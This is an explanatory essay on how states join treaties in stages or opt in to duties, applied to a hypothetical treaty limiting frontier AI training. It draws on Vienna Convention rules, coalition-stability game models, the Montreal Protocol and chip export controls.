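# Opt-in and staggered membership in treaties on frontier AI

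## How states become bound by a treaty, and how membership can be uneven

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. Membership is therefore often incomplete, and states rarely all join at the same time. One state may join at the start and another twenty years later, while a third accepts the main text but declines the inspections attached to it, and a fourth never joins. Drafters can plan for this by letting states join in stages (staggered membership) or by writing duties that bind only the members that separately accept them (opt-in clauses).

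Little of that planning exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Villalobos and Maas found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new international AI institutions lack detailed analysis of treaty design. No binding treaty limiting frontier AI had appeared in news reports up to early December 2026. A November summit on AI safety in Barbados ended with a political appeal but no agreement, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Binding texts exist on other aspects of AI, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights.

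Most of the rules on joining a treaty come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). States were slow to join the Convention itself, and some still have not. A conference adopted it on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but it entered into force only on 27 January 1980. United Nations records list 119 parties. The United States is not one of them, but *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) points out that the country appears to accept at least one of the rules below as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and needs no signed text.

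### From an agreed text to a binding duty

Negotiators must adopt a treaty's text before states can use any flexible membership clauses in it. By default, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires every state taking part to agree, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority picks another rule. A unanimity requirement can stall a proposal that most states support. In November 2026, more than 120 countries negotiated in Geneva over autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The forum needs unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the outcome was two more years of talks.

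Adoption fixes a treaty's wording and brings its procedural clauses into effect, such as those on how to join, but the main duties do not yet bind any state. States then sign. In most modern multilateral treaties, a signature expresses only an intention to seek consent later and creates no legal duty to join. Strictly, a signatory is a state that has signed but may not yet owe the main duties, which is why Bradley complains about newspapers calling every member of a treaty a signatory.

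A state usually consents to a treaty by ratifying it, which means depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), on which the Vienna Convention was based, stresses that ratification is an international act, separate from any vote in a national parliament. That vote comes first and can fail. An American president can sign a treaty but often needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, or a majority in both houses of Congress, before the country can join. The British executive can ratify treaties with almost no constraint from Parliament.

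Accession has the same legal effect as ratification but requires no prior signature. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, describes it as the usual route for a state that missed the signing period or could not sign for domestic reasons. Treaties normally permit accession from the day after signing closes. Some disarmament treaties, including the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, permit it only once they are in force.

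A state that has ratified a treaty may have few obligations until the treaty enters into force. If the treaty doesn't specify how this happens, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires consent from every negotiating state, so any one of them can block it. Drafters therefore usually set a threshold, which is the number or kind of states whose consent is enough. A state becomes a party only when the treaty is in force for it. If a state consents after the treaty has entered into force, the treaty takes effect for that state on the date of its consent unless the text sets another date.

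### The time in between, and the states outside

Years can pass between signature and ratification. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988. During this interval, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same obligation until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

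This duty is weaker than it sounds. Bradley reads the drafting history as showing that a signatory need not comply with the treaty, or even with its most important provisions, but may not change the status quo so much that it could no longer perform its side after ratifying, or that the others would lose what they bargained for. In the drafting debates, the Polish jurist Manfred Lachs gave the example of a country that signs a treaty with several others to reduce their armed forces, then enlarges its own before ratifying. For human rights treaties the duty probably does little, because one state's abuses before ratification do not deprive the others of what they bargained for. There is almost no state practice to settle exactly what the duty forbids.

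The duty is also easy to end. The United States signed the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, in December 2000. In May 2002 it told the UN Secretary-General by letter that it would not become a party and had no legal obligations from its signature. Bradley considers this consistent with Article 18, but he also sees a strategic problem, because a government can shape a text and sign it without ever intending to join.

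States that want substantive duties earlier can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional application suits duties that are easy to start and stop, such as exchanging information.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for states that never consent to it. A non-party can accept a particular obligation, but only expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can also bind non-parties by becoming customary law, though this cannot be relied on to happen quickly.

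### Who joins, when, and for which duties

The most visible kind of unevenness is in which states join. It matters legally because, under Article 34, a state outside the treaty breaks no treaty obligation by doing what the parties have agreed not to do.

Membership can also be uneven over time, which is easier to overlook because a list of members doesn't show it. Two parties may have joined a decade apart, or the same duty may begin earlier for some parties than for others. Withdrawal also makes membership uneven. A state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

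Parties to the same treaty may also accept different duties. Article 17 of the Vienna Convention lets a state consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other consenting states agree, so drafters who want opt-in duties have to provide for them. Under the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, a joining state must accept at least two of the annexed protocols and may add others at any time, according to the United Nations handbook. Framework conventions instead start with a general text and fill in the duties through later protocols. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported a September proposal of this type.

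A state can also seek an exception for itself through a reservation, a unilateral statement made on signing or joining that excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. The International Law Commission treats any statement that does this as a reservation, even if the government calls it an "interpretation". A treaty can prohibit reservations, and even if it does not, a reservation is invalid if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states may object to a reservation, and under the general rule a state has accepted it if it does not object within twelve months of being notified or by the time it joins, whichever is later. But every party must accept the reservation if the limited number of negotiators and the treaty's purpose show that each consented only on condition that the whole text apply among all parties.

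Reservations are reciprocal. If state A uses one to exempt itself from a provision, state B gains the same exemption in its dealings with A. This makes sense for tariffs, which B can raise against A alone, but much less for a limit on training AI systems, because B cannot exceed the limit towards A while respecting it towards everyone else.

Amendments can leave parties with different obligations even if they all started with the same ones. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. A state that joins later normally becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the original version governs its relations with parties that have not accepted the amendment. A technical limit on AI would need frequent revision, and each revision could leave some states bound only by an earlier version.

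### An invented treaty with four states

Suppose a conference adopts a Training Limits Treaty on 1 March 2028. Each party must report its large data centres and prevent anyone on its territory from training a model above a fixed ceiling of compute (the computing power used in training, mainly from specialised chips). Parties can also opt in to foreign inspections. States can sign the treaty for one year and accede to it after that. It enters into force when the tenth state ratifies, which happens on 1 January 2030. The table shows where four invented states stand on 1 July 2031.

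| State | What it has done | What it owes on 1 July 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Arden, an early party | Signed in 2028, ratified in May 2029, accepted inspections | The ceiling, the reports and the inspections, all since 1 January 2030 |
| Brell, a signatory | Signed in 2028, has not ratified | Only the Article 18 duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
| Corvia, a late party | Acceded on 1 April 2031, declined inspections | The ceiling and the reports, since 1 April 2031 |
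| Dunmere, an outsider | Neither signed nor acceded | Nothing under the treaty |

Two years earlier, on 1 July 2029, none of the four states was bound by the ceiling. Arden had ratified the treaty, but the treaty was not in force, so Arden's position was close to Brell's. If the treaty had allowed provisional application, Arden could have been reporting its data centres since 2028.

Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally apply to acts or situations that ended before it bound the state concerned. Because Corvia joined late, it has breached nothing if a Corvian company finished an enormous training run in December 2030, and the company may keep and use the model unless the treaty also covers existing models. Corvia's neighbours may dislike this result. But if a run began in February 2031 and was still under way on 1 April, Corvia has to stop it on that day.

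Brell is the hard case because it is legally an outsider, like Dunmere, but has one extra duty, and it is debatable whether that duty forbids a single run above the ceiling. Brell could still obey the ceiling after ratifying, which suggests that the run is lawful. But if the treaty exists to keep anyone from building a system of a certain power, one run might destroy what the other states bargained for. That would make Brell's case more like Lachs's example of the growing army than like a human rights treaty. I would not base a safety case on the reading that the duty forbids the run, and the parties should not either.

 

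Brell could in any case end the duty with a letter, as the United States did in 2002.

### Why frontier AI is an unusual case

The number of members is a poor measure of how much a frontier AI treaty covers, because so few states and companies develop the technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Barbados summit that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The White House's safety accord with American industry is voluntary and not a treaty. The companies at its follow-up meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. If Dunmere hosts companies like these and stays out of the treaty, most frontier training may remain uncovered even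 if a hundred other states ratify. If Arden and Corvia host them all, those two parties could be nearly enough. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the summit's appeal.

The supply of chips is concentrated too, which gives some states leverage over others that Article 34 does not remove. A treaty cannot oblige Dunmere to stop training large models, but a party that controls the best chips can refuse to sell them. The United States already restricts chip sales outside any treaty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under approved export licences, and that new American rules also restrict renting advanced processors in data centres abroad. This leverage may weaken as China tries to build its own chips, which US Treasury Secretary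 Scott Bessent gave as the reason Chinese orders for the H200 were scarce, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

Harm from AI systems also crosses borders, whether or not the states involved have joined a treaty. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Under a treaty that made states responsible for such damage, Barbados would have a claim against the laboratory's home state if both had joined. If the home state had not joined, Barbados would have no claim against it under the treaty.

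## Why states join or stay out, and how penalties and benefits change the choice

Barbados would want the laboratory's home state in that treaty, but the home state would be agreeing to pay for other people's losses, and nobody can make it join. Persuading states to accept a limit on frontier training is even harder, because the main benefit also reaches states that refuse. If Arden and Corvia stop training models above the ceiling and the world becomes safer, Dunmere also becomes safer and can keep training them.

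Economists say a state free rides when it enjoys the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Players within a country can escape the dilemma with a contract that a court enforces, but no court can do that between states, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer staying in and complying to leaving.

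### Twenty equal states

The usual test of whether a treaty can hold is whether its coalition is stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The test comes from the study of price-fixing cartels, whose members limit their output to keep the price up while outside firms sell as much as they like at the same high price. In 1983, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and colleagues examined when such a cartel survives in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the idea to pollution treaties. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds that a coalition must also be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no treaty.

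In an example with twenty identical states, each state gains 1 for every state that restrains its AI developers, itself included, and loses 4.5 if it restrains its own. A state would gain 1 and lose 4.5 by acting alone, so it doesn't act. If all twenty act, each gains 20 and loses 4.5, for a net gain of 15.5.

Suppose some of these states form a treaty and decide together what its members will do. When one member restrains itself, it gives up 4.5 and every member, itself included, gains 1. Four members would therefore do nothing, because each member's restraint would leave the group 0.5 worse off, while five members would come out 0.5 ahead.

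| States in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (nobody restrains itself) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 19 | 14.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 15.5 | no outsiders |

If one of five treaty members leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the remaining four, so they give it up too. The leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. An outsider's payoff would fall from 5 to 1.5 if it became the sixth member, so it stays out, and the treaty remains at five members. All twenty states would be much better off if they all joined, but full membership can't last. A state that left would raise its payoff from 15.5 to 19, because the other nineteen would still find restraint worthwhile.

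The five-member treaty produces a total gain of 77.5, a quarter of the 310 available if everyone took part. With 200 states instead of twenty, five would still join, but their treaty would produce only 2.5 per cent of the possible gain. In both models in Barrett's 1994 paper, self-enforcing agreements likewise can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Five states join because restraint costs 4.5. If it cost 15.5, sixteen would join and the treaty would capture 80 per cent of the possible gain, but that gain would be only 90. So large coalitions form in this model when there is little to gain. Barrett calls a similar result depressing: cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the most, because states then have a strong incentive to stay out that only a large penalty can offset.

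States deal with each other for decades, and in theory, patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any outcome, including cooperation, by threatening to punish defectors. Barrett argues that this threat can fail if the players can renegotiate, since after a defection they may all prefer to forgive and start again. Two players can still sustain full cooperation under that condition, but three or more may be unable to, and he thinks it a gross error to treat a world of about 190 countries as a two-player game. It may be less of an error for frontier AI, as discussed below.

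### Adding a penalty for staying out

Suppose each member now imposes a penalty on each outsider, for example by refusing to trade with it. A state that joins an existing treaty of five or more members gains 1 from its own restraint and loses 4.5, a net loss of 3.5, but it escapes the penalties. Joining leaves it better off if the penalty from each member, multiplied by the number of existing members, exceeds 3.5.

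If each member imposes a penalty of 0.75 on every outsider, then with five members each outsider faces a total of 3.75, and the sixth state joins because doing so leaves it 0.25 better off. With six members the total rises to 4.5, so the seventh state has more reason to join than the sixth had, and the incentive keeps growing until all twenty have joined.

At a penalty of 0.25 per member, the same five members impose a total of only 1.25, and no other state joins. Fourteen members would impose exactly 3.5, which leaves the next state indifferent, so a state gains by joining only once more than fourteen are in. With the same states and the same penalty, the treaty can therefore settle at either five members or twenty, depending on what each state expects the others to do. Moving from five to twenty requires a way to bring in many states at once, such as a minimum participation rule. If the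 penalty per member is below about 0.18, even universal membership is unstable, because nineteen states can't impose a large enough total penalty to keep the twentieth from leaving.

A benefit that members give only to each other has the same effect as a penalty, because a state compares what it gets inside the treaty with what it gets outside. The strength of that effect depends on who controls the benefit. In the example, each member contributes a small part of the penalty, so a treaty with few members can impose only a small one. But if one member is the only maker of something every state needs, and its refusal to supply it lowers an outsider's payoff by more than 3.5, every other state joins, however few have already done so. Most proposals to use AI chips as an inducement depend, usually implicitly, on this version of the argument.

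Payments can bring reluctant states into a treaty only if something else keeps the payers in. Suppose the five founders pay each of the other fifteen states a little over 3.5 to join. Each founder pays about 10.5 and is left with 5, ten times what it got from the small treaty. But a founder that quits while the other four keep paying gets 19. The four would keep paying, since they would still net about 1.4 each and would get nothing if the arrangement collapsed, so the founder quits. Carraro and Siniscalco obtained larger coalitions from payments by letting some states commit themselves not to leave, but Barrett counts such commitments among the assumptions that solve the problem in theory.

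### Where frontier AI departs from the model

States differ widely in their AI capabilities. Suppose only Arden and Dunmere can train frontier models. When either restrains its training, every state gains 8, but the state restraining itself also loses 12. Either one acting alone therefore has a net loss of 4, while if both act, each has a net gain of 4. If Dunmere left, Arden would have no reason to continue and both would fall back to 0, so Dunmere is better off staying. A treaty between the two is stable in this case and covers all frontier training, so the other eighteen states would add nothing to its coverage by signing.

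This result is much more encouraging than the twenty-state result, but it depends on Arden noticing quickly when Dunmere resumes training and responding in time. A short period of secret progress could give Dunmere a lead that Arden never closes. The outlook also worsens as more states become able to train frontier models, because a third capable state brings back the difficulties that two states can avoid.

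The pollution model also leaves out the gain from being ahead. An outsider in the example benefits from others' restraint but gains no lead over them. In AI, each competitor that stops may make the remaining developers richer or militarily stronger relative to the rest. If that lead is worth 0.25 to an outsider for every member holding back, it cancels a third of the 0.75 penalty. The sixth state then no longer joins, and joining pays only if more than seven states are already in. If the lead is worth 0.75 or more per member, joining never pays, and the last state outside has the most to gain by staying out.

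Governments also disagree about the danger. A state that sees none expects no benefit from its own restraint or anyone else's, so it weighs the full cost of 4.5 against the penalties. At a penalty of 0.75 per member, it joins only once more than six others have. Penalties can therefore bring in such a state, but Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and he doesn't count a state with no interest in the benefit as one. In an AI treaty, the parties would accuse an outsider of exploiting their restraint, and the outsider would reply that they wanted to preserve their lead. There is no agreed measure of the danger that would show who was right.

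Imposing penalties also usually harms the members that impose them, which the example left out. If a member loses 0.2 for each outsider it punishes, each of the five founders would lose 3 by punishing all fifteen outsiders, six times what it gains from the treaty. With nineteen members and one outsider, each member would lose only 0.2. The threat is therefore least believable at the start, when it is most needed. Barrett suggests looking for penalties that the parties would want to impose anyway, and his main example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

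### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987 and in force since 1989, phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its drafters combined a penalty for non-members with easier terms for poorer members, and later added funding.

The penalty was a trade ban. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, every party had to stop importing the main controlled substances from outsiders from 1 January 1990, and later paragraphs extended the ban to further groups of chemicals. The original text, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), also allowed imports from an outsider if a meeting of the parties found it in full compliance with the controls and it had submitted data to prove it. The ban therefore penalized states for failing to follow the controls more than for failing to join. An AI treaty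 could make the same exception for a state that accepts the limit and the checks but cannot ratify for domestic reasons.

Refusing to trade normally hurts both sides, which can make a threat to do so hard to believe. Barrett argues that the parties' threat to ban trade with outsiders was credible mainly because of leakage, the movement of restricted production to states outside the treaty. Leakage usually weakens a treaty by rewarding states that stay out. But a party that closed its own CFC plants and then bought CFCs from an outsider would have lost the industry without protecting the ozone layer, so it had its own reason to enforce the ban.

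Some companies had another reason to like the restrictions. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) describes deep divisions among the firms that made cooling chemicals. Several, including large American ones, were already patenting substitutes and expected the treaty to speed up their sales abroad. It is less obvious that any frontier AI developer would profit from a training limit in this way, though a company that sells monitoring tools or meets a safety standard early might.

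A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay compliance by ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China, which wanted economic growth and a smooth transition, joined in 1991 once the payments were settled. India worried about sovereignty, fairness and the cost of regulating its own firms, but joined in 1992 to obtain the payments and avoid the trade ban.

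Barrett is more reserved about the fund than its reputation would suggest. In his account, the payments replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. The trade ban made this bargain enforceable, and the payments made the ban look fair to states that had caused little of the damage.

Membership grew over two decades. When the treaty entered into force, 29 states and the European Economic Community had joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* records when each state joined, and the dates are far apart even among the first eight states in alphabetical order.

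| Year of joining | States | Running total of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Argentina | 1 |
| 1992 | Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda | 3 |
| 1999 | Albania, Armenia | 5 |
| 2000 | Angola | 6 |
| 2004 | Afghanistan | 7 |
| 2009 | Andorra | 8 |

None of the eight had joined when the import ban began. Timor-Leste ratified on 16 September 2009, and IISD (2009), a sustainable development institute, reported that the Protocol had become the first environmental agreement with universal participation, at 196 parties. But late ratification is poor evidence of free riding. Armenia became independent in 1991 and Timor-Leste in 2002, and a small state with no CFC industry can leave a treaty unratified for years because nobody in the responsible ministry has taken it up.

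Researchers can still use ratification dates to estimate whether one state's decision to join speeds up or delays the next. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) does this by modelling joining as a repeated choice whose benefit rises over time. Under pure free riding, each new member should make the remaining states less eager to join. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental ratification, reports that Wagner found the opposite for the Montreal Protocol. Ratifications reinforced one another and shortened the average time to join by 12 per cent, or 208 days. Trade and economic dependence seem to have contributed most, ahead of reputation and fairness, and trade relationships accounted for an 11 per cent reduction in the time to ratify.

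The direction of these estimates supports the penalty model over the pure free-riding model, but the effect is modest, at 208 days out of an average delay of between four and five years. Bellelli and colleagues also think the trade effect was probably stronger for Montreal than for other treaties because of the explicit ban. Another study in their survey, by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, found only weak incentives to free ride on Montreal. If so, the ban had only weak incentives to overcome, and its success is less informative about a limit on something as valuable as frontier AI.

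### Chemical weapons, climate clubs and the wider record

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies a similar penalty to a security problem. It bans chemical weapons and restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members, with stricter limits on the more dangerous ones. Parties may not transfer the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Three years after the treaty entered into force, this ban extended to a second list, which includes chemicals with commercial uses. For a third list, of chemicals that industry produces in bulk, the exporter needs a certificate from the importing state about their use.

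The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. The American chemical manufacturers' association had campaigned for ratification and warned that staying out could cost the industry as much as $600 million a year in sales. The US government also wanted a seat on the executive council and American inspectors on the staff from the start. The deadline mattered for both reasons, and it is unclear from this case which mattered more. The Convention's limits on trade with non-members have not persuaded every state to join. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of an American military strike.

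Climate change looks more like AI in one respect, because the restricted activity runs through the whole economy. Nobody has tested a trade penalty on it at full scale, but Nordhaus (2015) simulated one in *Climate Clubs*. He divided the world into fifteen regions and let a club of them agree on a minimum carbon price, from $12.50 to $100 a ton. The club charged a uniform tariff of up to 10 per cent on all imports from non-members. With no tariff, the only stable clubs made minimal cuts. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff could not hold a broad club together.

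The same is true in the twenty-state example. If restraint reduced a state's payoff by 9.5 instead of 4.5, a penalty of 0.25 would be too small to make the state join, even if the nineteen others all imposed it. A penalty that brings every state into a lenient treaty may bring very few into a strict one, such as a treaty that caps the most valuable training runs.

Nordhaus chose a flat tariff partly to avoid having to calculate how much carbon each product contains, which Barrett had called virtually impossible. But a tariff on everything an outsider sells also raises prices for the club's own consumers. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

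The clearest evidence across treaties that trade penalties encourage countries to join comes from Neumayer's comparison of six agreements and 175 countries, summarised by Bellelli and colleagues. How much a country traded was linked to its decision to join only for the three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and CITES, which covers endangered species. He found no significant link for the other three, including the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. This pattern is what one would expect if the restrictions themselves influenced countries' decisions.

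The survey also reports that Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi compared 200 environmental agreements and found that tighter obligations reduced participation, while stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. An AI treaty might therefore keep its inspections without losing many members, but the result may not carry over, because states have more to hide in AI laboratories than in, for example, refrigerator factories. Two later studies in the survey, both co-written by Koubi, found that financial or technical help made ratification more likely.

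Powerful states can also press others in opposite directions. The United States opposed the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, while the European Union promoted it. Schneider and Urpelainen found that third countries tended to side with the power they depended on more. If the United States or China opposed an AI treaty, states that buy its chips or borrow its money would face similar pressure to stay out.

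Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, use ratification dates of global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020 and allow states to leave as well as join. In their simulations, mechanisms that make each accession encourage the next can help a universal coalition form faster.

High membership doesn't prove that a treaty has overcome free riding. Bellelli and colleagues note that real treaties attract more members than the classic models predict, but that researchers often cannot tell whether members do more than they would have done without a treaty. Barrett points out that every state may join and comply because negotiators asked for so little that no state had a reason to refuse. States would probably be quick to join a frontier AI treaty that limited training runs to a size larger than any company planned.

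### Chips, models and markets as inducements

Proposals for frontier AI mostly rely on benefits that members can withhold from states that stay out. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI safety at home and prevent harmful capabilities from spreading. Members would share in the benefits of AI as compensation for the burden of regulation.

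Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more specific penalty. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites, would check whether states properly regulate frontier training. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced AI chips. The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for each chip and a registry, then add records of who holds each chip, with random audits, and later build control features into the chips.

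Belfield's case rests on how few companies make the equipment. For each controlled item with both civilian and nuclear weapons uses, he counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. This single-supplier version of the penalty can work before many states have joined. It needs every important supplier to cooperate, which is partly why chip-producing states' own groupings, such as the American-led Pax Silica, matter. Belfield says his scenarios are much weaker if developers find ways to train frontier systems with less computing power or spread training across many sites.

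Withholding chips, like the Montreal ban, serves the parties' own purpose, and the resemblance is closest when the treaty limits training. If Arden limits training at home but sells chips to Dunmere, the forbidden runs can move there, so Arden has a reason to refuse the sale even if its chipmakers lose money. But if Arden mainly wants to stay ahead, it would refuse the sale with or without a treaty, and Dunmere would gain no chips by joining.

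*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) also proposes trade restrictions. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, and states would ban imports made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. The import ban would put pressure on a state that has its own chips but needs foreign customers. However, customs officers would have to find out whether a supplier three steps back used an AI system to design a part, a problem that Nordhaus's flat tariff avoids. The parties to the Montreal Protocol threatened a similar ban on products made with, but not containing, the controlled chemicals. They never imposed it, and Barrett notes that they never needed to.

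Access to AI models could also be an inducement. The owner can sell it as a monitored service, limit it to older systems and cut it off if a party breaks the rules. A chip is much harder to take back once shipped, unless it has built-in controls. But access that the owner can restrict or withdraw is unattractive to rely on. A government that gave up its own programme in return for access to Arden's models would then depend on Arden's goodwill. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of early promises to share AI benefits among the main political obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. Barrett saw a similar difficulty in the ozone fund, but here a state with a large enough lead in AI might have little to fear from breaking its word.

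Some benefits of membership outweigh its burdens only when the treaty already covers much of the world's frontier capacity. Suppose that membership is worth 10 to a developer if the treaty covers all frontier capacity, and proportionally less if it covers only part. Following the rules costs 3. The treaty fines violators 20, and imperfect monitoring gives a compliant member a 5 per cent chance of being fined by mistake, an expected loss of 1. Joining and complying is then worthwhile only if coverage exceeds 40 per cent. Because coverage is measured by capacity, one leading state might reach that threshold alone, even if a hundred small states did not.

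The treaty must also make cheating unattractive. Suppose a member that secretly breaks the rules saves the 3 it would spend on compliance, gains another 2 and spends 1 on concealment, leaving it 4 ahead before any fine. If monitors catch half of all cheaters, cheating adds 9 to the expected fine, so members comply. If monitors catch only one in ten, cheating adds just 1, and the parties would have to raise the fine above 80 to stop it. But with coverage at 60 per cent, membership is worth 6, and honest developers refuse to join once the fine passes 60. No fine can then deter cheating and still keep honest developers in the treaty. Better detection solves this problem because it discourages cheating without driving them away.

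Barrett is more optimistic about compliance. He argues that a penalty big enough to keep a state from leaving a treaty will also keep it from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is act like a non-member. When Russia threatened to break the Montreal Protocol, an implicit threat of trade restrictions was enough to deter it. But the argument assumes that the other parties know about the violation. A state that hides a training run can escape the penalty, which it could not do by withdrawing openly.

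The coverage calculation also generously assumes that an outsider gains nothing however many others join. An outsider would share in the safety that the treaty produced, and would gain more as coverage grew. The 10 should therefore include only benefits that members can keep from outsiders. If most of the value of membership is a lower risk of catastrophe, wider coverage makes staying out more attractive, as in the original twenty-state example. The incentive to join then has to come from access to chips, models and markets.

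### China and the limits of withheld chips

Whether access to foreign chips can induce a state to join a treaty depends on how much the state needs them. Suppose a state would lose 3.5 on balance by joining and 4 by being cut off from foreign chips. It would join. If its own factories could make up a quarter of the loss from the cutoff, that loss would fall to 3 and the state would stay out, even if its chips were worse than the best foreign ones.

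China is the case that matters most. Treasury Secretary Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, but that doesn't settle how far along China is. China may have good enough chips of its own, or Beijing may be accepting worse ones for now so that its manufacturers have customers. Bessent's guess that China is probably many years behind fits the second explanation better, but he had an interest in presenting American policy as a success. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, so weak demand for it is little evidence of how China would respond to an offer of the best ones.

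If he is right about the gap, a credible offer of top chips would still be worth a lot to China for some years. But foreign controls give a state a strong reason to build its own chip factories, which would make those controls useless. China would also have to believe that supplies would continue after it joined, and each new restriction makes that harder to believe. The new American limits on renting processors abroad close a loophole that a treaty would also have to close, but no treaty is on offer.

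We can therefore learn little from the present controls about how well chips would work as an inducement, because China cannot get the controls lifted by accepting a limit on training. To use chips as an inducement, the United States would have to promise China advanced chips if it joined and submitted to checks. Bessent said instead that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An administration that believes this will find it hard to make such a promise, and Beijing would have trouble trusting one.

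Chip access is probably a stronger inducement for states with no advanced chip industry. Few of them train frontier models today, but they could host data centres for companies escaping a limit elsewhere, so their membership would reduce leakage. For a state that can increasingly supply itself, the two-state example suggests that the other leader's restraint could be the inducement. China would have a reason to stop training above the ceiling if the United States also stopped and each could check the other. Each could get that restraint only from the other, whereas chips can be made at home or bought from a third country.

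## How many states, and which ones, must join before anyone is bound

If China and the United States would each stop training above a ceiling only if the other did too, neither wants to ratify first and then wait. An entry-into-force threshold addresses this by delaying the main duties until enough states have ratified. Drafters can define "enough" as a number of states, a share of the regulated activity, or a list of named states.

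### Counting, weighing and naming

Most treaties take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. The examples in the United Nations handbook run from two ratifications, for a 1956 convention against slavery, to sixty for the International Criminal Court. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five. Requiring a minimum number protects a state from taking on the duties almost alone. No single state can stop the treaty from taking effect, because any state can take another's place. For the same reason, the rule does nothing to bring in the states that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications and entered into force in January 2021. It now has 75 parties, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, and all nine states that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted its first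 review conference.

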